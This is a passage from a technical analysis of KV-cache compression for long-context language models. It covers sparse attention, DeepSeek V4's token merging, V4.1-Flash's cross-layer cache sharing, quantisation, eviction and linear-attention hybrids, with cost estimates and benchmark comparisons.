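The 54 TB of processor memory in the launch version of the Vera Rubin rack could hold 768 caches of this kind, each a million tokens long, which is enough for three times as many users as HBM alone. Fetching the selected entries for all of them would take about 1.7 milliseconds per step at the connection's full speed. In practice it would take longer because the entries are scattered across memory in pieces of about a kilobyte. If Nvidia halves the processor memory, as TrendForce reported, the rack's processor memory could hold 384 caches.

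Hwang tested the same idea, in a method called LOCKS, on a small model, GLM-4-9B, using a GH200, which pairs a GPU with a CPU and its memory. LOCKS divides the cache into pages of neighbouring tokens and keeps a compact summary of each page on the GPU. The summaries take up 4 to 10 percent as much space as the cache. Some frequently used pages also stay on the GPU, and the rest of the cache goes to CPU memory. At 256,000 tokens, the GPU served 14 requests at once instead of three, and total output was about four times that of dense attention with the cache in HBM.

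This is good evidence that capacity is a softer limit than the HBM arithmetic suggests, although Hwang's test stopped at 256,000 tokens.

### Training with sparsity or adding it later

DeepSeek converted a finished dense model, but a developer can also train with sparse attention from the start. An early example, Native Sparse Attention (2025), runs three kinds of attention side by side, as *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains. One reads compressed summaries of the whole context, another reads selected blocks in full, and the third reads a sliding window of recent tokens.

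Lai and colleagues' design keeps only the selection. It scores each block of 128 tokens by its best-matching token and reads the 16 best blocks, always including the current one, for 2,048 tokens in all. They trained three versions of a 109-billion-parameter model on three trillion tokens each. One was dense throughout, one was sparse after a short warm-up, and one switched from dense to sparse for the last 400 billion tokens.

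On RULER, a set of synthetic retrieval and counting tasks, the natively sparse model scored 77.5 at 32,000 tokens, the converted one 75.7 and the dense one 75.0. On HumanEval, a programming test, the scores were 64.0, 57.9 and 61.0, in the same order. Training with sparsity from the start seems to work at least as well as dense training, while late conversion sometimes lowers scores by a few points. Each version was trained only once, so small differences could be due to chance.

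At one million tokens, the sparse design did 28.4 times less attention arithmetic than grouped-query attention, and on H800 chips it ran prefill 14.2 times as fast and decode 7.6 times as fast.

The longest comparison of trained sparse attention is *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026), from Alibaba. It describes a model in which one layer in four attends to the full context. The team replaced those layers with sparse ones, whose indexer averages the keys of four neighbouring tokens before scoring them. Accuracy dropped clearly when the team trained only the indexer and then switched on the selection. It recovered after they trained the whole model with the selection on, which took about 200 billion tokens for the final model.

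Other methods add sparse attention to an already trained model at inference, with no further training. *Coarse Semantic Blocks for Efficient Training-Free Sparse Attention* (Kobayashi, Yamaguchi and Tokui, 2026) groups similar keys into blocks of about 2,048 tokens and selects blocks for each query until they cover one sixteenth of the context. At one million tokens, this cut prefill time for Qwen3.5-35B on one H200 from 173.5 to 57.4 seconds.

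The table compares dense and sparse versions of the same models. In MRCR, a model must return one of eight similar passages from a long conversation. HELMET is a broader set of long-context tasks.

| Model | Tokens read | Test and length | Dense | Sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, trained | 2,048 | MRCR, 128,000 | 97.1 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, trained | 2,048 | MRCR, 1 million | 20.7 | 26.4 |
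| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, trained | 2,048 | RULER, 512,000 to 1 million | 90.1 | 93.0 |
| MiniMax test model, converted | 2,048 | RULER, 128,000 | 72.0 | 72.1 |
| MiniMax test model, converted | 2,048 | HELMET, 128,000 | 46.5 | 45.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, no training | 1 in 16 | MRCR, 512,000 | 56.4 | 50.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, no training | 1 in 16 | Five RULER tasks, 1 million | 73.2 | 73.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, no training | 1 in 16 | Five RULER tasks, 1 million | 63.2 | 55.2 |

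One sixteenth of a million tokens is 62,500, about thirty times the 2,048 that the trained models read. Most of the sparsity therefore comes from training. Training also changes how the workload grows, because a fixed share of the context gets larger as the context does, while the trained models read 2,048 tokens at any length.

At one million tokens, Qwen's sparse model beat the dense one on MRCR, which is encouraging, but it scored only 26 percent, so neither version is usable for that task at that length. The team had trained the sparse model on sequences of 256,000 tokens, and both versions' MRCR scores fell sharply beyond that.

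### How much sparsity costs accuracy

Pope's warning that too much sparsity hurts quality largely holds for methods without training, but the loss depends heavily on the task.

Nawrot and colleagues tested six such methods on nine tasks, varying the share of tokens read. When a question had one answer in one place, models could read a twentieth of the context with almost no loss of accuracy. When they had to find several separate facts, accuracy fell substantially if they read only a tenth to a fifth of the context. On tasks that involve the whole text, such as finding the most frequent words, or a chain of scattered clues, some methods lost accuracy even when models read a third or half of the context.

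The same study found that models tolerate more sparsity on longer inputs. When they read a twentieth of the context, the average relative loss was about 33 percent at 16,000 tokens, 26 percent at 32,000 and 20 percent at 64,000. To hold the loss at 20 percent, they needed to read about 1,600 tokens at a context of 16,000 and 3,300 at 64,000. The number of tokens needed roughly doubled as the context grew fourfold, which happens to match Pope's square root. If that pattern continued, which is a big assumption, a model would need to read about 13,000 tokens at a context of one million.

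Sparse attention can fail because it reads too few tokens or because it selects the wrong ones. Hwang gave Qwen3-4B a perfect selector, which computed the exact attention weight of every page before choosing. With 64 tokens per step, the model still solved none of the problems from AIME 2026, a hard mathematics competition, though it solved 56 percent of MATH-500, an easier set. With 512 tokens, LOCKS matched full attention on AIME, while Quest, an older method, still scored zero.

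Sparse attention can also make answers longer, which cancels part of the saving. *Lil* (2026) tested five methods on three models and found outputs up to 90 percent longer than with full attention. With small attention budgets, the models repeated themselves to rebuild lost context. With larger ones, they sometimes found the answer but kept checking it and forgot that they had already given it.

For trained models, the evidence comes from shortcuts that make the indexer miss some entries. In Park and Hwu's tests on GLM-5.3, accuracy on RULER was 81.8 percent with the full scan, 77.5 with their clustering shortcut and 62.6 with an earlier one that groups neighbouring tokens. On LongBench-v2, which tests reasoning over long documents, all three scored between 61 and 64. Selection errors hurt retrieval most, so the damage can fail to show up in a test of general reasoning.

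Still, Pope's objection doesn't show that trained sparse attention has reached its limit. At one million tokens, 2,048 is 0.2 percent of the context, but Qwen's model lost nothing measurable on RULER. A model also makes a new selection in each sparse layer and for each output token, so a long answer can draw on far more than 2,048 tokens. The risk is greater in tasks that need broad coverage. In Lai and colleagues' converted model, the score on RULER's word-counting tasks fell by 1.4 points at 128,000 tokens, and document ranking on HELMET fell by 2.1. These losses are small, but developers have published little about such tasks at a million tokens.

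### A large saving that didn't lengthen DeepSeek's window

DSA's gain is large enough to count as an algorithmic unlock when bandwidth is the bottleneck. Pope estimates that bandwidth grows 1.5- to 2-fold per chip generation, so hardware would need three to five generations to match DSA's ninefold cut in data read. But DSA slightly increased the memory each token occupies, and DeepSeek trained V3.2 at the same 128,000-token sequence length as its predecessor. The million-token window came with V4, which merges neighbouring cache entries before selecting among them. At that length, V4 needs a tenth of the cache V3.2 would, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

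## Merging tokens and sharing the cache between layers

DeepSeek's V3.2 stores an entry for every token in each of its 61 layers, although it reads only a few of them at a time. DeepSeek's next models store far fewer. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes three ways to shrink a cache, whose savings multiply. A designer can make each entry smaller, merge several tokens into one entry, or let several layers share a cache:

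cache bytes per token = bytes per entry × entries per token × layers with their own cache

The size of the cache depends on the size of each entry, the number of entries per layer, and the number of layers that store their own cache. Halving all three cuts the cache to an eighth. Grouped-query attention and latent attention change only the size of each entry. The two DeepSeek-V4 models, from 2026, mainly reduce the number of entries, and V4.1-Flash, which DeepSeek put into service in September 2026, mainly reduces the number of layers that store their own cache.

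### How DeepSeek-V4 merges tokens

V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them per token. V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. Both accept one million tokens. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, almost all their layers alternate between two designs, compressed sparse attention (CSA) and heavily compressed attention (HCA).

A CSA layer merges every m = 4 tokens into one entry. From the vector hⱼ of token j, it computes two candidate entries, aⱼ and bⱼ, and a list of raw weights for each, yⱼ and zⱼ:

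aⱼ = A hⱼ,  bⱼ = B hⱼ,  yⱼ = Y hⱼ,  zⱼ = Z hⱼ

A, B, Y and Z are learned matrices, and each result has 512 numbers. Entry i combines the a candidates of its own four tokens with the b candidates of the four tokens before them. The layer adds a learned bias for each position to the eight sets of raw weights and applies a softmax, so that they add up to one. With sⱼ and rⱼ as the finished weights, the merged entry is

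cᵢ = Σ (own block) sⱼ ⊙ aⱼ + Σ (previous block) rⱼ ⊙ bⱼ

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying number by number. The softmax runs separately for each of the 512 numbers in an entry, so some can come mostly from one token and others mostly from another. Every token contributes to two entries, which presumably helps with phrases that cross a block boundary, but the layer still stores only one entry per four tokens.

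The layer then selects entries with DSA's indexer, using merged indexer keys. V4-Pro reads k = 1,024 entries for each new token and V4-Flash reads 512. Each entry stands for four tokens, so V4-Flash covers about as much text per layer as V3.2 did with its 2,048 tokens, and V4-Pro covers twice as much.

An HCA layer merges m′ = 128 tokens at a time, without overlap:

cᵢ = Σ (own block) sⱼ ⊙ aⱼ

Merging every 128 tokens into one entry leaves about 7,800 entries at one million tokens. The layer reads all of them, so it needs no indexer. But each entry has 512 numbers, or only four per token, so it can't preserve much detail.

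A merged entry mixes all the tokens in its block, so a token may attend only to blocks that ended before it. With merged entries alone, it would miss the tokens just before it. Each layer therefore also keeps the latest 128 tokens unmerged in a sliding window, which takes up the same few megabytes at any context length.

Each entry serves as both key and value for all heads. V4 marks position by rotating the last 64 numbers of each entry, instead of storing a separate position key as latent attention does. It then applies a reverse rotation to the attention output, so that the result depends on the distance between tokens.

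### A tenth of V3.2's cache

DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro at one million tokens needs 27 percent of V3.2's computation per output token and 10 percent of its cache. For V4-Flash, the figures are 10 percent and 7 percent. The V4 cache is about 2 percent of the size it would be with a common form of GQA that has eight KV heads of 128 numbers each, stored in 16 bits.

DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro's cache is 10 percent the size of V3.2's, and the models' published dimensions give about the same figure. Each V4 entry has 512 numbers, with 448 stored in eight bits and the 64 rotated ones in 16, for a total of 576 bytes. An indexer key adds 64 bytes. V4-Pro has about 30 CSA layers, which each store a quarter of an entry per token, and 31 HCA layers, which each store 1/128 of an entry. The total is roughly 4,900 bytes per token, or 4.9 GB for a million tokens. V3.2 would need 47 GB with most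 of its latents in eight bits. A Vera Rubin rack could hold about 4,000 V4-Pro users with a million tokens each, compared with about 430 for V3.2 at the same precision.

A similar count reproduces the savings in computation. The table shows the billions of 8-bit operations needed to generate one output token at one million tokens of context, counting each 16-bit operation as two and each 4-bit operation as half.

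| Work | V3.2 | V4-Pro | V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 74 | 98 | 26 |
| Indexer | 999 | 61 | 43 |
| Attention to selected entries | 70 | 18 | 4 |
| Attention to heavily merged entries | none | 129 | 42 |
| Total | 1,143 | 306 | 115 |
| Share of V3.2 | 100% | 27% | 10% |

The indexer accounts for most of V3.2's computation at this length. V4-Pro cuts the indexer's computation to a sixteenth, because only half the layers have an indexer, each indexer scores a quarter as many keys, and 4-bit arithmetic takes half as much compute. Attention in the HCA layers now takes the most computation. Both HCA attention and the indexer still need more computation as the context grows, so at ten million tokens V4-Pro would need about 6.5 times as much computation per output token as at one million.

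Merging is a better candidate for an algorithmic breakthrough than latent attention or DSA. It reduced the number of stored entries about eightfold. At the recent growth rate of HBM per GPU, hardware would have taken more than six years to provide the same gain. DeepSeek's context window also grew to one million tokens in the release that added merging.

Other developers already had million-token windows, so the industry didn't need DeepSeek's method to reach that length. DeepSeek could also have held a million tokens with V3.2's design, using ten times as much memory per user. For the longer window, DeepSeek also had to train V4 on longer sequences, starting at 4,000 tokens and extending them to 16,000, 64,000 and finally one million.

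### V4's accuracy at one million tokens

DeepSeek tested V4 on MRCR, the task of finding one of several similar passages, and on CorpusQA, which it considers closer to real use. It reran the tests for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro under the same setup.

| Model | MRCR, 1 million tokens | CorpusQA, 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.9 | 71.7 |
| V4-Pro, maximum reasoning | 83.5 | 62.0 |
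| V4-Flash, maximum reasoning | 78.7 | 60.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.3 | 53.8 |
| V4-Pro, no reasoning | 44.7 | 35.6 |
| V4-Flash, no reasoning | 37.5 | 15.5 |

V4-Pro beat Gemini on both tests but scored about ten points below Claude. Its MRCR scores stayed stable up to 128,000 tokens and declined visibly beyond that. These results show that a model can merge most of its context and still find passages fairly well in a million tokens.

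Reasoning nearly doubled V4-Pro's scores without any change to the design of its cache. Much of the information was therefore in the cache, but the model didn't extract it when it answered directly. A long chain of thought may help because it gives the model many more chances to select cache entries.

The effect of merging on accuracy is harder to determine, because DeepSeek published no experiment comparing models that differ only in whether entries are merged. The closest comparison is LongBench-V2, a test of reasoning over long documents, on which V3.2's base model scored 40.2, V4-Flash's 44.7 and V4-Pro's 51.5. V4-Flash did better than V3.2 with less than half the parameters, so merging probably did little damage on this test. However, DeepSeek also trained V4 on more varied data with more long documents, which could hide a moderate loss.

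The paper's list of limitations is mostly about complexity. To reduce risk, DeepSeek kept many components that had worked in preliminary tests, and it plans to find out which are essential. It also used two tricks to keep training stable, but it doesn't fully understand why they work. Other developers may therefore find V4 hard to copy, even though its weights and code are public.

### Four caches for 40 layers

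V4.1-Flash has 40 layers, but only four keep their own cache of the whole context. The others borrow one. DeepSeek calls the new attention design CSA2 and gives each layer one of three modes:

| Mode | Cache of the full context | Selection of entries |
|---|---|---|
| Full | computes its own | makes its own |
| Reindex | borrows from an earlier layer | makes its own |
| Reuse | borrows from an earlier layer | borrows from an earlier layer |

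In every mode, the layer computes its own queries and keeps its own sliding window of 128 tokens, so two layers that share a cache can still use it differently.

The first two layers use only the window. The next 18 merge pairs of tokens (m = 2) and form three groups of six, each with one Full layer followed by five Reuse layers. The last 20 layers don't merge tokens and share a single cache. The first is a Full layer, four are Reindex layers, and the other 15 are Reuse layers. Every layer after the first two reads 512 selected entries.

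The cache size follows from this layout. Three caches with half an entry per token and one with a full entry make 2.5 entries per token. An entry takes 288 bytes in a 4-bit format, and its indexer key takes 68, so the total is

2.5 × (288 + 68) = 890 bytes per token

This is the figure DeepSeek reports, about a quarter of V4-Flash's.

| Model | Bytes per entry, with indexer key | Entries per token, all layers | Cache for one million tokens |
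|---|---|---|---|
| V3.2, mostly 8-bit | 768 | 61 | 47 GB |
| V4-Pro | about 640 | 7.7 | 4.9 GB |
| V4-Flash | about 640 | 5.4 | 3.5 GB |
| V4.1-Flash | 356 | 2.5 | 0.89 GB |

V4.1-Flash merges tokens in blocks of two or not at all, whereas V4 merged them in blocks of four and 128. V4.1-Flash compensates for the reduced merging by sharing caches between layers. DeepSeek may have found that sharing reduces accuracy less than merging does, but it published no comparison.

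*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* credits Brandon and colleagues with sharing caches between layers in 2024. It also lists weaknesses in more recent variants: some share only the selection of entries, which saves no memory in the main cache; one uses the same selection in every layer, which limits performance; and another still keeps some layers with full attention. V4.1-Flash's contribution is to combine sharing with merging and small entries, and to let a layer borrow a cache without also borrowing the selection.

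The result also makes Pope's estimate of 1,667 bytes per token for Gemini 3.1 easier to believe, because DeepSeek has now published a design that stores about half as much.

### Skipping half the layers during prefill

V4.1-Flash treats its first 20 layers as an encoder and its last 20 as a decoder. In an ordinary transformer, each layer computes its cache from the output of the layer below it, so every input token has to pass through every layer. In V4.1-Flash, the decoder's cache of the full context comes directly from the output of layer 20:

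cache entries for the decoder = (output of layer 20) × (learned matrix)

Nearly all input tokens can therefore stop halfway through the layers. The model uses 8 billion parameters per token during prefill and 16 billion during decode, and prefill takes almost half as much computation. This suits agents, which read far more text than they write. DeepSeek adapted the idea from YOCO, a 2024 design in which the upper half of the layers reuses the cache of the lower half.

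The sliding windows complicate this, because each decoder layer computes its window from its own input. To rebuild them exactly, the server would have to run the last 20 × 128 = 2,560 input tokens through the decoder. This is a lot of computation when an agent adds only a short tool result to a long conversation. DeepSeek runs only the last 128 tokens and accepts that the windows will be slightly wrong. It calls this bounded replay, and it simulated the same error during post-training so that the model could adapt.

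DeepSeek also uses bounded replay to save disk space. Window entries took up almost half of the cache it stored for returning V4 users, although the servers needed them only for minutes. With V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek keeps the main cache on disk for at least 72 hours but puts the windows in a small pool of processor memory. If a window has expired, the server rebuilds it from the last 128 tokens. This change and the smaller main cache together cut the stored cache to about an eighth of V4-Flash's.

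Of DeepSeek's efficiency figures, the eightfold reduction comes closest to a measurement from live service, because it depends on what the company's servers stored. The others are counts of bytes and operations. Neither paper gives output speed or cost per token at one million tokens. Park and Hwu's timings of V4-Flash show that the indexer was still a bottleneck after merging.

### The scans that still grow with the context

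V4.1-Flash still uses an indexer to find the right entries, but most layers no longer run one. DeepSeek also reduced the work of the decoder's four Reindex layers. The decoder's first layer scores every entry in the shared cache, ranks blocks of eight neighbouring entries by their best score, and picks up to 2,048 blocks. The Reindex layers search only the entries in those blocks, at most 16,384.

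With one million tokens of context, the model scores about 2.6 million indexer keys per output token. It would score 6.5 million without the shared pool of candidates, and V3.2 would score 61 million. By DeepSeek's count, V4.1-Flash needs only a quarter more computation per output token at one million tokens than at 4,000.

DeepSeek describes this as nearly constant, which is fair up to one million tokens but not much further. Four layers still scan the whole context, so the extra work grows in proportion to its length. The table extends the calculation to longer contexts, assuming the same idealised Vera Rubin rack and $2 per GPU-hour as before.

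| Context | Cache per user | Computation per output token (4,000 tokens = 1) | Cost to process the input | Cost of a million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.89 GB | 1.25 | under 1 cent | about 1 cent |
| 10 million | 8.9 GB | 3.5 | about 11 cents | about 6 cents |
| 100 million | 89 GB | 26 | about $9 | about 60 cents |

Real costs would again be higher, probably several times higher. By comparison, processing ten million tokens with V3.2 would cost about $7. A context of a hundred million tokens would take up less than a third of one Rubin GPU's memory.

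This is good evidence against Pope's view that memory bandwidth rules out contexts of a hundred million tokens. Five months after Pope said so, DeepSeek was serving a model for which reading the cache at that length would cost less than a dollar per million output tokens. DeepSeek achieved this through several design changes, without unusual hardware.

However, the table shows only the resources that longer contexts would need. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash on sequences of up to one million tokens, and nobody has shown that it works beyond that. At a hundred million tokens, each layer would have to find the right 512 entries among 50 or 100 million. The computation needed to process the input would also still grow with the square of its length, which is why it rises about eightyfold between the last two rows.

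### What is known about V4.1-Flash's accuracy

The evidence on long contexts is thinner for V4.1-Flash than for V4. DeepSeek published no MRCR or CorpusQA score for it at one million tokens. The only long-context test in the paper is LongBench-V2, on which the base model scored 45.2, compared with 44.7 for V4-Flash and 51.5 for V4-Pro.

V4.1-Flash therefore matched V4-Flash with a quarter of the cache, but it has almost twice as many parameters and trained on 45 trillion tokens instead of 32 trillion. A larger model with more training should improve by more than half a point. It did improve a lot elsewhere, for example from 69.5 to 79.4 on HumanEval, a programming test. The smaller cache may have cancelled some of the gain on long documents. Model size could also explain the gap to V4-Pro, because V4.1-Flash scored much lower than V4-Pro on a test of factual recall too, 42.3 against 55.2.

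Agent tests are more encouraging. With a window of one million tokens, V4.1-Flash completed 30.0 percent of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 3.0, a test of long command-line jobs, compared with 7.6 percent for V4-Flash and 11.8 percent for V4-Pro. DeepSeek also found that the model kept improving on very long tasks when the maximum context was extended to one million tokens during reinforcement learning. So the window is useful in practice, even with a small cache. But DeepSeek attributes essentially all the gains from this stage of training to better tasks and data, so the scores don't measure the effect of the cache design.

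DeepSeek publishes no scores for the individual shortcuts, but it calls the loss from 4-bit storage marginal and the loss from bounded replay negligible. It acknowledges that the limits of the design "have yet to be fully characterized". It names wrong selections by CSA2 and inaccurate windows after a replay as possible causes of failure, and it plans more tests of retrieval over long contexts.

DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash with sparse attention from the start, at a sequence length of 64,000 tokens, and reported no instability, a result that is useful to other developers. V4-Flash had needed dense attention for its first trillion tokens. DeepSeek extended V4.1-Flash's sequence length to one million tokens for the last 11 trillion tokens of training, so at least one developer can now afford to train at that length.

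### Storing fewer bits

Quantisation, or storing each number in fewer bits, is the simplest way to shrink an entry. V4.1-Flash stores the main cache in four bits per number, with an 8-bit scale for every 16 numbers, so an entry of 512 numbers takes 288 bytes instead of V4's 576.

A coarse format can fail if a few numbers are much larger than the rest, because the large numbers fall outside its range or force small ones to zero. DeepSeek avoids the first problem by normalising each entry, which limits its length as a vector to about √512, so no single number can exceed about 22.6. The largest number DeepSeek saw in training was around 10, and the format can represent numbers up to 2,688. The shared scales address the second problem because a large number affects only the 15 others in its group.

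DeepSeek kept the sliding windows in eight bits and quantised the rest of the cache more heavily, because rounding harmed the windows more. This makes sense, as the model relies heavily on recent tokens. The windows are also so small that quantising them further would save little memory.

In an experiment by Ji and colleagues, Llama2-7B lost no accuracy on LongBench with a 4-bit cache, which suggests that older designs tolerate this too. But Llama2-7B has a short window, and a rounding error that is harmless among a few thousand tokens could still cause a wrong match among a million similar ones. Developers have published little that would show whether this happens.

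Quantisation also has a hard limit. Going from 16 bits to four saves at most a factor of four, and going from four bits to one would save at most another factor of four. V4.1-Flash has already achieved most of the savings possible with this method.

### Deleting tokens

Eviction methods delete cache entries that seem unimportant. They are attractive for long contexts because the cache can stay the same size however long the text gets, and most work on existing models without further training. But a later question may depend on a deleted token, as Nawrot and colleagues found.

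Hwang tested several of these methods against LOCKS, which keeps the whole cache and selects pages from it. The hardest test was AIME 2026, a mathematics competition on which Qwen3-4B could generate up to 38,912 tokens per problem. Three of the methods, R-KV, TriAttention and LazyEviction, shorten the cache during long reasoning. With a budget of 512 tokens, LOCKS matched the full cache, while all three scored far below it. With 2,048 tokens, the best competing method was still more than 14 points behind.

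Most of the damage was not visible on easier problems such as those in MATH-500, where the competing methods had largely caught up with the full cache at 2,048 tokens. With only 64 tokens, none of them reached 12 percent, while LOCKS stayed above 50 percent.

Quest also did badly on AIME although it keeps every token, so deletion isn't the only cause of these failures. Deletion can occasionally help. RocketKV, which combines it with selection, beat a perfect page selector on one retrieval task, perhaps because it removed distracting text. Hwang compared rival methods with his own and used small models, so the exact gaps may not carry over to larger ones.

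Merging seems the safer choice for long windows. A merged entry keeps some information from every token merged into it, and the model learns during training what to keep. An eviction method must predict, usually without training, which tokens will be needed to answer future questions. Llama 3.1 405B would have to delete all but about 1,700 of a million tokens to fit its cache into the 0.89 GB that V4.1-Flash uses.

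## Fixed-size memories and hybrid models

Even V4.1-Flash, which stores only 890 bytes per token, needs ten times as much cache for ten times as much text. Linear attention avoids this growth by keeping a fixed-size table of numbers in each layer. The layer updates the table with every new token, then discards that token's key and value.

### How linear attention updates its memory

In ordinary attention, the softmax turns scores into weights, so the layer has to compare the query with every stored key before it can average the values. Linear attention leaves out the softmax, which allows a different order of multiplication:

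Σ (qₜ · kₛ) vₛ = (Σ kₛ vₛᵀ)ᵀ qₜ

The sum in brackets doesn't contain the query, so the layer can keep it as a running total S. *MiniMax-01* (2025), a report by the Chinese company MiniMax, gives the update and the output in this form:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜ vₜᵀ

oₜ = Sₜᵀ qₜ

If keys and values have 128 numbers each, S has 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers per head, whether the model has read a hundred tokens or a hundred million. When the query matches one earlier key and all other keys are at right angles to it, the layer returns exactly the value stored with that key. When keys overlap, the layer mixes in other values too.

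Plain addition also causes trouble when a fact changes. Suppose a program sets x to 3 and later to 7. Both values go in under nearly the same key, and a lookup returns their sum. The delta rule fixes this:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ kₜ (vₜ − Sₜ₋₁ᵀ kₜ)ᵀ

The layer looks up what the memory currently returns for the new key, subtracts that from the new value, and writes only the difference. If β is 1 and the key has length 1, the next lookup of that key returns exactly the new value.

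Newer designs also let old entries fade. Gated DeltaNet multiplies each head's whole table by one decay factor per token, while Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), from Moonshot AI, uses a separate factor for each row. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that switching from Gated DeltaNet to KDA in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters improved mathematics scores by about 2 to 6 points.

State-space models, such as the Mamba family, have nearly the same design but were derived from equations for systems that change over time. Mamba 2 multiplies the old state by a decay factor that depends on the current token, then adds the new entry, much like linear attention with fading. *KV Cache Compression, But What Must We Give in Return?* (2024) describes Mamba 2 as a generalised form of linear attention.

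### What a fixed memory loses

A memory of b bits can be in at most 2ᵇ different states. If there are more possible texts than states, at least two texts must leave the memory in the same state, and the model can't reproduce both, whatever update rule it uses. An ordinary cache avoids this problem because it grows with the length of the text.

Current models are surprisingly far from this limit. The state of the 24 linear layers in Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from Alibaba, holds about 12.6 million numbers, according to *Joint KV-Cache and Recurrent-State Quantization in Hybrid Linear-Attention LLMs* (2026). At 16 bits per number, the state holds about 200 million bits. Eighteen bits are enough to identify a token in a vocabulary of 200,000, so the state could in principle hold about 11 million tokens word for word.

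Reading the memory is a much tighter constraint. A table of 128 rows can return exact values for at most 128 unrelated keys, because a space of 128 dimensions has only 128 independent directions. Even if no two heads store the same thing, all 768 heads together can hold only 98,304 exact entries, or about one for every ten tokens in a million-token context. The model can learn which tokens to write strongly and which to let fade, but like an eviction method, it has to do this before the question arrives.

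In a theoretical paper cited by *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026), Wen, Dang and Lyu also call retrieval from the context the key bottleneck of recurrent networks, the family to which these models belong. *MiniMax-01* argues that linear attention has a larger capacity than softmax attention, but its calculation counts only the running total that softmax attention keeps while it goes through the keys, and omits the cache that it rereads for each new token. The claim also conflicts with MiniMax's own experiments, in which purely linear models matched softmax models on most tests but did badly at finding a sentence hidden in a long text. The report concludes that purely linear models are unsuitable as language models.

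Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) tested recall in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*. They trained three-billion-parameter models with different kinds of memory and asked them to find a passkey in a long text. Every model in the paper's table except the full-attention one has sliding-window layers that attend to the latest 8,000 tokens.

| Model, percent of passkeys found | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
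|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Sliding window only | 100 | 50 | 26 | 13 | 7 |
| Sliding window and Mamba 2 | 99 | 49 | 26 | 13 | 7 |
| Sliding window and Gated DeltaNet | 100 | 50 | 26 | 13 | 7 |
| Sliding window, full attention in every sixth layer | 100 | 93 | 88 | 69 | 21 |

An 8,000-token window covers half of a 16,000-token text, a quarter of 32,000 and a sixteenth of 128,000. The scores in the second, third and fourth rows follow these fractions almost exactly. The models apparently found the passkey when it was still inside the window and almost never otherwise, so the fixed memories added nothing to recall on this test. Larger models with more training might do better. A passkey is also unusually hard to retain, because nothing in the surrounding text suggests it will matter.

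Converting a finished model to linear attention works even less well. In *Sliding-window beats linear attention*, Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues (2026) compared a dozen conversion methods with a sliding window that needs no training and also keeps the first four tokens. At 4,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B with a window of 128 tokens found 9 to 17 percent of hidden items, depending on the task. LoLCATs, a conversion method that adds a linear memory to the same window, found 0 to 4 percent. The researchers did not test models that keep some full-attention layers, and they accept that linear attention may work much better in models trained with it from the start.

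### One full-attention layer in four

Developers therefore mix the two kinds of layer. The linear layers handle most of the processing cheaply, and a few full-attention layers look up details. *KVBuffer* (2026) gives this as the reason for hybrids such as Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear. Only the full-attention layers add to the cache:

memory per user = fixed state + bytes per entry × full-attention layers × context length

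If one layer in four has full attention, the cache is a quarter as large. Qwen3.5-4B has eight such layers, each with four KV heads of 256 numbers:

2 × 8 × 4 × 256 × 2 = 32,768 bytes per token

With full attention in all 32 layers, the model would need 131,072 bytes of cache per token. The hybrid version needs a quarter of that, plus a fixed state of only 25 MB, which the cache outgrows after 768 tokens. Its memory use therefore still grows linearly with context length, but at a quarter of the rate.

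The table compares three hybrids with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which has no linear layers. The hybrids' figures assume two bytes per number.

| Model | Layers with linear attention | Fixed state | Cache at 1 million tokens | Cache at 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 24 of 32 | 25 MB | 33 GB | 328 GB |
| MiniMax-Text-01 | 70 of 80 | 147 MB | 41 GB | 410 GB |
| Kimi K3 (latent size assumed) | 69 of 93 | 217 MB | 25 GB | 246 GB |
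| DeepSeek V4-Pro | none | none | 4.9 GB | 49 GB |

A model with four billion parameters needs almost seven times as much cache as one with 1.6 trillion, even though three quarters of the smaller model's layers store nothing per token. How compactly the remaining layers store their entries matters more than the mix of layers. Using attention in only a quarter of the layers also cuts the attention arithmetic during prefill to a quarter, but that arithmetic still grows with the square of the input length.

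A hybrid that pairs linear layers with sliding windows avoids any growth in memory use as the context gets longer. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) describes this as one of two common kinds of hybrid. But the Gated DeltaNet and Mamba 2 models that failed to find passkeys have this design.

### MiniMax's four-million-token hybrid

MiniMax-Text-01, released in January 2025, was the first large test of linear attention. It has 456 billion parameters and uses 45.9 billion of them per token. One softmax attention layer follows every seven linear ones. MiniMax trained the model on inputs of up to one million tokens and ran it on up to four million, twice the window of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

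The hybrid design made those lengths possible on modest hardware. MiniMax wanted to process more than a million tokens on one server with eight 80 GB GPUs. With the weights stored in eight bits, 184 GB remain free, and a four-million-token cache takes 164 GB. If all 80 layers had used softmax attention, a one-million-token cache would have taken 328 GB.

Hybrids also did well in early accuracy tests. A three-billion-parameter hybrid scored 98.0 on needle retrieval, while versions with sliding windows in place of the linear layers scored between 41 and 58. In a comparison of two 28-billion-parameter models, the hybrid scored 32.2 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, and the softmax model scored 28.2.

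Yet MiniMax returned to full attention for its next generation, M2, which uses it in all 62 layers and has a window of 192,000 tokens, about a twentieth of its predecessor's. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that the company found "no variant that reliably matches full attention quality in production settings".

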